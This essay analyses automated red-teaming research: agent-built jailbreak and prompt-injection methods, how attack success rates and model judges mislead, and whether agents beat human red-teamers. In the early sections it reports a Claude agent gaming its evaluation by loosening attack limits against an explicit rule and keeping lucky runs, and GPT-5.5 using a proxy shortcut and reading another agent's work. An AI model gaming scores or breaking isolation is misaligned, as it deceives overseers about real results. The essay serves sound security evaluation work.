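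A long period of tuning followed a successful merger. Opus 4.6's run on the practice task produced 124 versions, and at least 87 of them changed only settings. The best, version 82, was version 26 with different settings. Version 26 had merged two earlier versions, both modifications of the same published method. Tuning a single design took up 46 of the 124 versions.

More adventurous changes often went badly. Three versions that altered the same published method in other ways had losses above 10, although the agent could have copied a method with a loss under 4 from the library. Such failures matter little in a loop, because each one takes only a few minutes before the agent moves on.

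The team found that new ideas came mainly after tuning stopped helping, when the agents added ways to get a stalled search moving again. One of these techniques was already known in another field, and the team cites a 2003 handbook for it. The methods that set the records were built from existing parts. In the practice run, the additions came after version 82, and none of them beat it.

The team says it saw no fundamental novelty in the algorithms, but the gains are still real. With 33 methods there are 528 possible pairs, before considering which parts to take from each or how to set them, and human researchers had evidently left good combinations untried. Academic incentives may be part of the reason, since a paper that combines two known methods and tunes the result for weeks is hard to publish as a contribution. That obstacle doesn't affect an agent's search.

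### Gaming the score

Late in the first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, from about version 95, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the evaluation. It gave its attacks more room than the rules allowed. It tried many random starting points and kept the lucky ones. It also started new runs from the previous run's best answer, which made each look better than it would have from scratch. The loss fell sharply, but the gain did not carry over to the held-out queries.

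The team's published instructions tell the agent not to override the evaluation's settings. If they applied to this run, Claude broke an explicit rule when it loosened the limits on its attacks. Trying many starting points is a more ordinary fault that human researchers also commit, sometimes without realising it.

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut on the practice task that lowered the loss without producing a better attack method. The rules permitted the shortcut, but the team had not foreseen it. The team told GPT-5.5 not to pursue the idea and left the resulting version out of the main comparison.

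The excluded version, which used GPT-5.5's shortcut, had a loss of 0.04 on the held-out practice cases, lower than that of any method in the table above. The held-out cases exposed Claude's gaming because Claude had fitted its answers to particular cases. They did not expose the shortcut, which worked on any case of the practice task. Its weakness showed only when the team tried it on a different task, against Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the tuned earlier method. Anyone evaluating a research loop on its own proxy score could have reported this version as the best, even with carefully separated data.

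The third incident occurred in a GPT-5.5 run where the team had supplied only one earlier method. GPT-5.5 found that a Claude run was using the same processors, looked at Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The team stopped the GPT-5.5 run, rewound the conversation to before this happened, and continued from there.

Isolation failed because two agents that should have been independent could read each other's files. The run was supposed to measure what an agent could do from a single starting method, and it would not have measured that if GPT-5.5 could draw on Claude's work. Only someone who read the record would have known. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 meant to cheat, and reading a colleague's work is normal in research.

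The team concludes that some benchmarks stop being meaningful measurements once agents can optimise against them directly. They suggest using such benchmarks as environments for producing new methods. The agent's score then matters less than whether the methods work elsewhere, which the Meta-SecAlign test was able to show.

### Are the results a lower bound?

The team argues that current research loops should count as a "lower bound" on what research agents can do. The agents beat every earlier method mainly by recombining old ideas, so agents with new ideas would presumably go further. The team also suspects that its set-up may have held the agents back. Each experiment was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway, examine what was going wrong and try something small. A looser set-up might produce more original methods.

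The claim is obviously correct in one sense, because some agents did achieve these results and later ones will presumably be able to do at least as well under the same conditions. But the bound applies to the best agents, and GLM-5.1's results make clear that not every agent can be expected to reach it.

The conditions in *Claudini* favoured the agents. They had the target's weights or those of similar models, 33 working methods, a score that responded to small improvements, and nobody trying to stop them. Someone attacking a hosted model has no gradients, gets much less information from each attempt and may lose the account. *Claudini* therefore sets no lower bound on how well agents would do against hosted models. Agents could be both much better at white-box attacks than these results suggest and worse at black-box ones.

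Human supervision also contributed to the 92% that GPT-5.5 eventually reached against Meta-SecAlign-70B. The team redirected GPT-5.5 away from its shortcut and rewound the run in which it read Claude's work. Without supervision, it might well have spent its remaining attempts refining a version that lost to Optuna on the real task.

The team has a stronger case that better agents or better set-ups would do more under similar conditions. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) tested whether models could break published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system go wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real-world defences and the later Opus 4 broke 30%. On simplified defences resembling exercises from hacking competitions, the two were almost level, at 75% and 79%. The newer model's advantage appeared mainly on the messier problems,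 which are closer to what a research loop faces. Opus 4.6 has also been superseded, and Mao and colleagues have already used Opus 4.8 in their loop.

The *Claudini* runs were also inefficient in a way that could be fixed without a better model. The agents spent most of their versions on tuning, which language models may not be very good at. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine tuning methods on Karpathy's original task, with 24 hours and three repetitions for each. Four were conventional, four used language models, and one was a hybrid of the two. When the methods could only adjust a fixed set of settings, the conventional ones found better values than the language models did, even with Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models helped the hybrid more than they helped the methods that relied on a language model alone.

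This result is compatible with *Claudini*, where Opus 4.6 easily beat Optuna, because Optuna could only change settings there, while the agent could also change the method. Together the two studies suggest having the agent propose new combinations and a conventional program tune them. Opus 4.6 used 46 versions to tune one design. If Optuna had done that work, the agent could have tried dozens of other designs. The finding may not carry over from training a small language model to attacking one, but it is a specific reason to expect that the same agent could have done better.

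The evidence that the set-up suppressed original ideas is weaker. Gautam and colleagues found that their agent did better when it could rewrite its whole program, but this gives little support to the team's suspicion because the agents in *Claudini* already had that freedom. They lacked a way to run small, partial experiments, and neither study tested whether that would help. AutoRISE's agent worked under a rather different set-up and didn't clearly invent anything either, which is some reason to think the limit lies in the models.

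More rounds of the same kind probably would not have helped much. Opus 4.6 reached its best result on the practice task at version 82 of 124, and Claude had turned to gaming the score by about version 95 of its first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. A direct test of the team's explanation for the lack of new ideas would give the same agent the same library and total computation, but let it run partial attacks and diagnostic experiments as well as complete attacks. If the agent still only recombined published methods, the explanation would look much less likely.

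## What an attack success rate measures

*Claudini* reports attack success rates of 80% and 47.5% against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which a judge decides the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a written rubric or another model. Researchers run the attack on a set of requests, mark each result 1 or 0, and take the average. The same attack on the same model can have very different rates depending on the requests chosen, the number of attempts allowed and the judge used.

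Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks. A researcher who sends 50 versions of one forbidden request and gets one harmful answer will often record one success out of one, not one out of 50.

### Three ways to score the same replies

Suppose a tester tries an attack on the school maths tutor, using ten exercises and five attempts at each. The tutor gives the finished answer in six of the 50 replies, and these six come from four exercises. On a rubric from 0 to 5, each finished answer gets 5 points. Another 20 replies contain strong hints and get 2 points each, and the remaining 24 get 0.

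| What the tester reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 6 of 50 replies | 12% |
| Success within five attempts | 4 of 10 exercises | 40% |
| Average rubric score | 70 of 250 points | 28% |

All three results are correct. The average score is the hardest to interpret, because a tutor that always gave a 2-point hint and never the answer would average 40%, a worse score than this tutor's. It helps to have more than one of these figures. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a paper by UK AISI researchers, reports both an average score and a best-of-50 score.

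### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Goel and colleagues note that an attacker only needs to succeed once, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can easily try many times.

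The formula fails when attempts are not independent or when some requests are easier than others. If an attack always works on two requests out of 100 and never on the other 98, it succeeds on 2% of attempts, and after 50 attempts at every request it has still broken only 2% of them. When difficulty varies between requests, using the average p always makes the formula's result too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets banned will do worse.

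The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, we would expect about 38% within ten, which is fairly close, but 99% within 100, so some cases were evidently much harder than others.

The rate also depends on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards, so one model can have several accurate rates. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With extra safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

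Attack success rates aren't comparable when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their new attack and 31% for the gradient search of Zou and colleagues. For each request, the new attack collected 392 replies and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the older attack got one reply. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

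They also reran part of the study on the same family of models. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% under most of the model settings they tried, but the success rate within 49 attempts varied widely. Some settings gave previously hopeless requests a small chance of success, which hardly changed the average per attempt but added up over 49 attempts.

### Errors in judging

Let p now be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that the judge miscounts as successes. On average, the researchers will observe

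observed rate = s p + f (1 − p).

Suppose 10% of attempts truly succeed (p = 10%), and the judge recognises 90% of the successes (s = 90%) but also marks 10% of the failures as successes (f = 10%). The observed rate is then 9% + 9% = 18%. The judge is right 90% of the time, yet the observed rate is nearly double the true one and half of the reported successes are false. This share grows as attacks get weaker. If p is only 1%, the observed rate is still 10.8%, and about 92% of the reported successes are false.

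Researchers who know s and f can calculate p as (observed rate − f)/(s − f). They need to have measured both on the kind of replies they are now judging, which is often the difficult part.

Goel and colleagues published error rates for five candidate judges they tested while building a benchmark. The one they chose missed 17.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. If an attack truly succeeded 10% of the time, the measured rate would be about 35%. Another candidate wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless replies but missed 84.8% of harmful ones, so the measured rate for the same attack would be under 3%. The team preferred false alarms to missed harm, and graded each system relative to a reference system instead of relying on the raw rate. They also said the judge was not accurate enough for the finished benchmark.

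Using the same judge for every model does not solve the problem, because s and f can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

In work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changing the judge reversed which of two models looked safer against the same attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

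### How reliable model judges are

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared model judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. People then labelled the replies that one judge model had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless).

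The team then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When requests contained no attack, one judge classified 45% of one model's replies correctly and 58% of another's.

The near-chance result covers only replies that a judge had already flagged, because people labelled no others. This left out the many plain refusals, which judges presumably get right. Leaving them out doesn't affect the finding that success rates are inflated, because a success rate counts flagged replies, and most of the flagged replies here were harmless.

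Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a judge counts 10% of failures as successes, and an attacker makes ten attempts at a request, all of which fail. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that it will record at least one success. One of the five attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. It had the highest reported success rate in the paper's main example, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. The fall from first to last is hard to dismiss, even though the correction is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed.

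Adding more judges may not help, because on some requests the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Other studies found less agreement. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), switching between two recent judge models changed the success rate on the same test by about 30 percentage points for two of the target models.

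*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared human and GPT-4o safety ratings of 300 replies in ten languages. People rated 136 unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe, an encouragingly small difference that would change a success rate from 45% to 50%. The totals could still hide disagreement about individual replies, because missed harm and false alarms cancel out.

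The instructions to a judge can matter as much as the choice of model. When Gautam and colleagues rewrote the rubric for AutoRISE, the share of flagged replies that were harmful rose from 66.5% to 91.3% with the same three judge models. The old rubric had flagged replies that merely discussed a harmful topic. The new one missed slightly more real successes, which seems a good trade. But the team tested the new rubric on existing collections of labelled replies, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can do much worse when the attacks and target models change. A human check of the replies AutoRISE produced would be stronger evidence.

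### What 40 test cases can show

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of cases. *Claudini*'s best agent-made method succeeded on 32 of 40 held-out queries and the best earlier method on 19. A 95% interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with such a result. One standard version, the Wilson interval, runs between

(r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

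where r is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96. For 32 of 40, the interval is about 65% to 90%. For 19 of 40, it is about 33% to 63%.

The intervals come close to overlapping but don't. Treating the two results as separate samples gives an interval of roughly 11 to 50 percentage points for the 32.5-point gap between them. So the agent's method is probably better on queries of this kind, but how much better is very uncertain.

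Both methods faced the same 40 queries, so a better analysis would compare which queries each one broke. In the case least favourable to the agent's method, it would have broken 21 queries that the earlier method missed and missed eight that the earlier method broke. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Chance variation in the queries is therefore a poor explanation for the whole gap, although this calculation does not account for how the team picked the two methods.

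A perfect score also has an interval. Success on 50 out of 50 cases, as in *Claudini*'s prompt injection test, is compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%. None of these intervals accounts for judge error, other target models or differences between repeated runs of the agent. They also assume that the cases are reasonably distinct. Forty rewordings of ten queries would provide much less information than 40 different queries.

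### Choosing the winner on the test

Suppose a team tests 100 variants of an attack on 40 cases each, and every variant has a true success rate of 60%. If the results are independent, the luckiest variant will score about 79% on average. A team that reports only that score will appear to have gained 19 points, even though no variant is better than the others.

This bias probably makes the 80% in *Claudini* somewhat too high. It probably also inflates the 47.5% somewhat, because that is the score of whichever of the 33 earlier methods did best on the test queries.

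The agent had more chances to get a high score by luck, but this makes only a small difference. In the imaginary case, the best of 33 equally good methods would score about 76% on average, 3 points below the best of 100. The agent's versions were also similar to one another and tested on the same queries, so their scores would have varied together, making it less likely that one would stand out by luck. Selection probably explains a few points of the agent's lead, but not most of it.

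The usual remedy is to report the winner's score on fresh cases, as *Claudini* does in its comparison of the four agents.

### Tuned and untuned baselines

Designers usually spend weeks tuning a new attack before publishing it, but they often run the older attack in the comparison with its original settings. The measured gain then combines the effects of the new idea and the tuning.

*Claudini*'s practice task lets us roughly separate the gains from tuning from the gains from new ideas. On held-out cases, GPT-5.5's method had a loss 1.92 lower than the best untuned earlier method, and tuning that earlier method closed 1.57 of the gap. For Opus 4.6, tuning accounts for a little over 40% of the improvement.

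The paper doesn't mention tuning the earlier methods for the comparison on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, so the 47.5% may understate what they could achieve. This possible lack of tuning is a bigger reason to doubt the result than the selection of the winner, because it would affect only the earlier methods.

A baseline can also be unfair because it gets too few attempts. In one study of 17 jailbreak methods, each method had about 50 attempts per request, while the plain request had one. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The study's best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but an attack adds little if it doesn't clearly beat repeating the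 plain request 50 times.

### Cost and number of queries

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p, provided the attempts are independent. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time at one cent per attempt costs 50 cents per success, while one that succeeds 40% of the time at a dollar per attempt costs $2.50. The second attack has 20 times the success rate but costs five times as much per success.

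The number of queries should be reported alongside the cost because it affects the risk of detection as well as the expense. The cheap attack needs an average of 50 attempts per success, and on a hosted model the provider could notice any of the failed ones.

The main measure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is the estimated amount an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber attacks alone. It was more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks.

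A cost estimate is more informative than a success rate for someone deciding whether a safeguard would deter an amateur. But each estimate is specific to one toolkit, which the attacker would have to obtain or build, and assumes little effort or skill. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, so a skilled attacker might pay much less. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is also mostly a one-time cost, since the attacker can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness.

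### Compliance and useful help

A pupil might trick a maths tutor into giving a full but wrong answer instead of a hint. A judge that only checks whether the tutor gave an answer will count this as a success, even though the hint would have helped the pupil more.

The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model complied, not whether its information was accurate, so code that would never run could still count as harmful. The paper cites work by Mei, Yan and their respective colleagues showing that many supposed jailbreaks produce instructions that are invented or useless in practice. It also cites Panfilov and colleagues, who found that models sometimes give deliberately false answers that sound harmful enough to fool a judge. A success rate can therefore overstate the danger even when people have checked it.

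The requests can be as misleading as the answers, because some may not be forbidden at all. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were failing. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, might do so in seven, and clearly would not in two.

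*Claudini* tested attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter, and counted an attack as successful if the filter labelled a harmful query as safe. A program can check the label, which largely removes judge error. But the 80% success rate measures only one step of a real attack, because an attacker would also need to get the model behind the filter to answer, and the answer would have to be correct.

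Testers need experts or reference answers to measure how useful a jailbroken model's help is. They can also compare the model with a similarly capable one that has no safeguards, as UK AISI has done. Severity ratings are meant to reflect usefulness along with other factors.

### Questions to ask about a claimed gain

Not every test needs a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can simply show that a flaw exists, and one working jailbreak is enough for that. Their criticism applies when someone uses rates to claim that one attack is stronger or one model safer. They found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code, so some of these questions may have no answer. If a paper reports that a new attack raised the success rate from 40% to 65%, a reader should ask:

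- Is this the share of attempts, the share of requests broken within some number of attempts, or an average score?
- Did both attacks get the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation?
- How many distinct requests did the researchers test, and would answering them actually cause harm?
- How often was the judge wrong on replies from these particular models and attacks?
- Did the researchers choose the winning version before or after seeing its score on the test cases?
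- Did they tune the older attack as carefully as the new one, and does the new one beat repeating the plain request?
- How much money and how many queries did each success take, including the cost of finding the attack?
- Did anyone check that the answers were correct and would help someone do harm?

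## Whether agents outperform human red-teamers

Papers on automated attacks often begin with the cost of testing models by hand, but then compare the new attack only with other programs or stored attacks, as Gautam and colleagues did for AutoRISE. A claim that an agent is "better than manual methods" can therefore mean that it beat an algorithm people designed, the same algorithm after careful tuning, or people attacking by hand. The evidence that agents beat untuned algorithms is good, but it is weaker for tuned ones, and it is still unsettled whether agents beat skilled people.

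### Agents against algorithms

Most of the studies described so far compare an agent with existing algorithms at or near their published settings, and the agent usually wins. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes another such agent, which combines existing attack tools and learns from experience how to use them. It did better than two earlier automated red-teaming systems in most settings and slightly worse than one of them in a single setting. The same tests included six individual attack tools, but three of these often did worse than sending the harmful request with no attack at all, so an agent that beats such tools hasn't necessarily achieved much.

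*Claudini* is the main test of agents against tuned algorithms. On its practice task, three of the four agents beat the best tuned method and the fourth did worse. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes comparing attacks with the same number of calls to the target, but an equal budget doesn't ensure that an algorithm is well tuned.

An agent could beat every published algorithm and still lose to a skilled person, because the algorithms may be worse than people. In 2025, when a large study tested both algorithms and people, the usual view was that people were better.

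### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Designers usually evaluate such defences with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program. The researchers objected to this practice and instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested.

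Three of the defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add text to the model's prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on known attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. Most designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

For each defence, the team chose the automated attack it thought most likely to work. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and it got past Data Sentinel in every case. The team tested the other eight defences with a search program. One language model proposed injections, another graded the results, and the program built on the most promising injections. It ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI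 agent handles tasks such as workplace messages and travel bookings. The program could query the target up to 800 times per case.

The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, the hardened model that *Claudini*'s agents later broke, rose from a claimed 2% to 96%. Results for the remaining seven defences, which can protect different models, depended heavily on the model being protected.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
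|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of why fixed attacks are misleading. The benchmark's standard attack never worked on it, even without a defence, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. However, the paper's headline claim, that adaptive attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against most defences, does not hold for GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that the prompt-based defences gave no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That looks like a real but inadequate benefit, although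 the drop may only reflect a bad run, since the team reports that its results varied a lot between runs.

People did much of the work behind these automated results. They matched an attack to each defence, wrote the scoring rules and checked the successes by hand. When they also gave the search details of how MELON works, its success rate against that defence on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 95%. Neither the search nor the trained attacker was a research loop, because no agent revised the attack procedure.

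### Five hundred people and one search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, covering ten models and five of the defences. Contestants typed an injection, watched the target's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They beat every challenge. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

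The gap between 100% and 69% is weak evidence of a difference in skill, because the 100% combines the results of everyone who tried. Up to 500 people attempted a scenario, whereas the search had one run. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

Individual results are more informative, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the search, which beat the other two. That gap is about two scenarios and could easily be luck, so the search was roughly as good as the best of the three.

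The conditions also differed. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, while the search received the filters' confidence scores. The competition paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions that might fail.

This makes the contestants' success rates hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. It seems more likely that the people attempting the defended version were more skilled, or were reusing attacks that had already worked, than that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack.

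Nasr and colleagues conclude that human testers remain a valuable complement to automated ones, and their results support this. A large group of people found successful attacks in the nine or so scenarios where the search found none. But this does not show that a typical red-teamer would have beaten the search, or would beat a current agent. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose its attacks, and Google has since released much stronger models.

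### GPT-Red and the average contestant

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, meaning that it learns at the same time as the models it attacks and has to find new weaknesses as they improve. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red can write and run code, and it can try drafts on its target before submitting a final attack.

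OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. Its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a success rate of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people.

It isn't clear what the 13% measures. The announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while the paper refers to an average attack success rate. It can hardly be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke as a group, because they broke 13 of 37 (35%) even against Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted attack in more scenarios than any other model in the contest.

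OpenAI's 13% is more plausibly an average over individual attacks. Contestants could see the target's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Across the whole contest, they succeeded on 3.2% of all attempts but on 12.8% of the attacks they submitted. The 12.8% is close to OpenAI's figure, but it covers 13 models and the match may be a coincidence.

If the 13% is an average of this kind, GPT-Red beat an average that included attacks by beginners. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants' experience varied widely and that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A company hiring red-teamers would presumably want people with that level of skill.

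GPT-Red was also better prepared than the contestants, because it had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The contestants faced GPT-5.1 only in the second of the contest's two main waves, under a made-up name, and made fewer attempts on it than on any other model.

GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write one attack without testing it, and did clearly better when it could test drafts. The human contestants could test theirs, so GPT-5.5 roughly matched them with less access to the target. This is decent evidence that an ordinary frontier model could already do as well as the average contestant, but it doesn't show how such a model would compare with the best contestants.

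Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red may not be generally better than people, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack it would miss. Their test could not measure this advantage, since the scenarios were fixed and nobody got credit for noticing a danger the organisers had overlooked.

OpenAI presents one class of attack as a novel discovery by an early version of GPT-Red, though its paper acknowledges that another research group found it at around the same time. The agent may well have found it independently, which would be impressive, but people in the 2025 contest had used it too. Dziemian and colleagues counted nearly 14,000 uses, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified.

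### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard offers evidence on the narrower question of how much a person's experience adds to a random search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online forums, and built software that combines them into complete attacks. The software randomly picked 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations. One experienced red-teamer specified another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice.

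The team tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats). To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests were tried on a larger sample, and those that passed that stage were tried on all 72. The three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to this last stage.

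An automated judge scored each reply on three measures, and a reply had to pass all three to count as a success. When checked against 600 human labels, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than reported.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost per find, random search | Found among 500 expert attacks |
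|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,000 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert specified half as many attacks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. They also worked across more domains.

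### What the expert contributed

Timm and colleagues argue that the expert exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, only more effectively. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of the expert and the random search had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the domains that were easy for one were easy for the other. But the expert could only combine techniques already in the collection and had to spread the attacks evenly over its 23 basic approaches, so the experiment didn't test whether people are better at inventing new techniques.

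Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI draws a broader conclusion, that people are still better than hill-climbing search at telling a pattern that will generalise from a lucky local result. Hill-climbing search repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. Gleave may be right, but FAR.AI's comparison did not test this. It compared a person with years of experience to a random search that chose all its attacks without using earlier results.

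A program that learned from its results might have closed part of the gap with the expert. The five techniques that the expert favoured most, relative to the random search, all raised success rates in the random results. Five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered success rates. A program could have tried a few hundred random combinations, measured which techniques helped and concentrated on those, as agents in a research loop routinely do. FAR.AI did not test such a program, so it is unknown how much of the expert's advantage it would recover.

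The expert also had to specify the attacks in advance and did not tailor them to any particular model, whereas a person working normally would read the replies and adjust. The expert's results reflect what one person already knew, and a different red-teamer's advantage could be much larger or smaller.

Neither the random search nor the expert, who drew on experience with known techniques, found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the Wilson interval, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.4%, which would mean that hundreds of thousands of the possible combinations work. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which respond to the target and can work better on well-defended models but cost much more to run. The results on these two models therefore give little evidence about the value of human judgement.

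People also decided which domains to test and what to count as harmful help, and this comparison doesn't measure how well they did so. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that agents shift human judgement to decisions like these, including what to probe, how to interpret the findings and what risk is acceptable. That reasonably describes current practice, but it doesn't show that people make these decisions better than agents would, because nobody in these studies asked an agent to make them.

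### An experiment on equal terms

Few studies give people and agents equal time, access and targets. Each of the three discussed here leaves at least one of these unequal, but a fairer experiment would be relatively simple to design.

The organisers could write 150 new scenarios with harmless rules, such as the maths tutor's ban on finished answers, so that they could publish the results safely. They could recruit 30 experienced red-teamers and start 30 independent runs of an agent. Each person and each run would get a random selection of the scenarios, the same published techniques to start from and the same replies from the target. Rewards would depend only on success, not on brevity. A group of people working with the agent would be worth adding, since many professionals will probably work that way.

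Nasr and colleagues had 29 scenarios. A comparison would need about 150 scenarios on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 75%, and more if people or runs differ greatly from one another.

Agents and human red-teamers can't have equal time, money and queries all at once. The usage fees for AutoRISE's 15 hours of runs would pay for about 70 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The organisers should therefore record the time, cost and number of queries behind each success and compare the two sides at several limits on each. An agent might be ahead when both sides spend the same amount of money but behind when both send the same number of queries. Such an agent would be a serious threat to a downloadable model, but less of one to a hosted service that bans accounts after repeated attempts.

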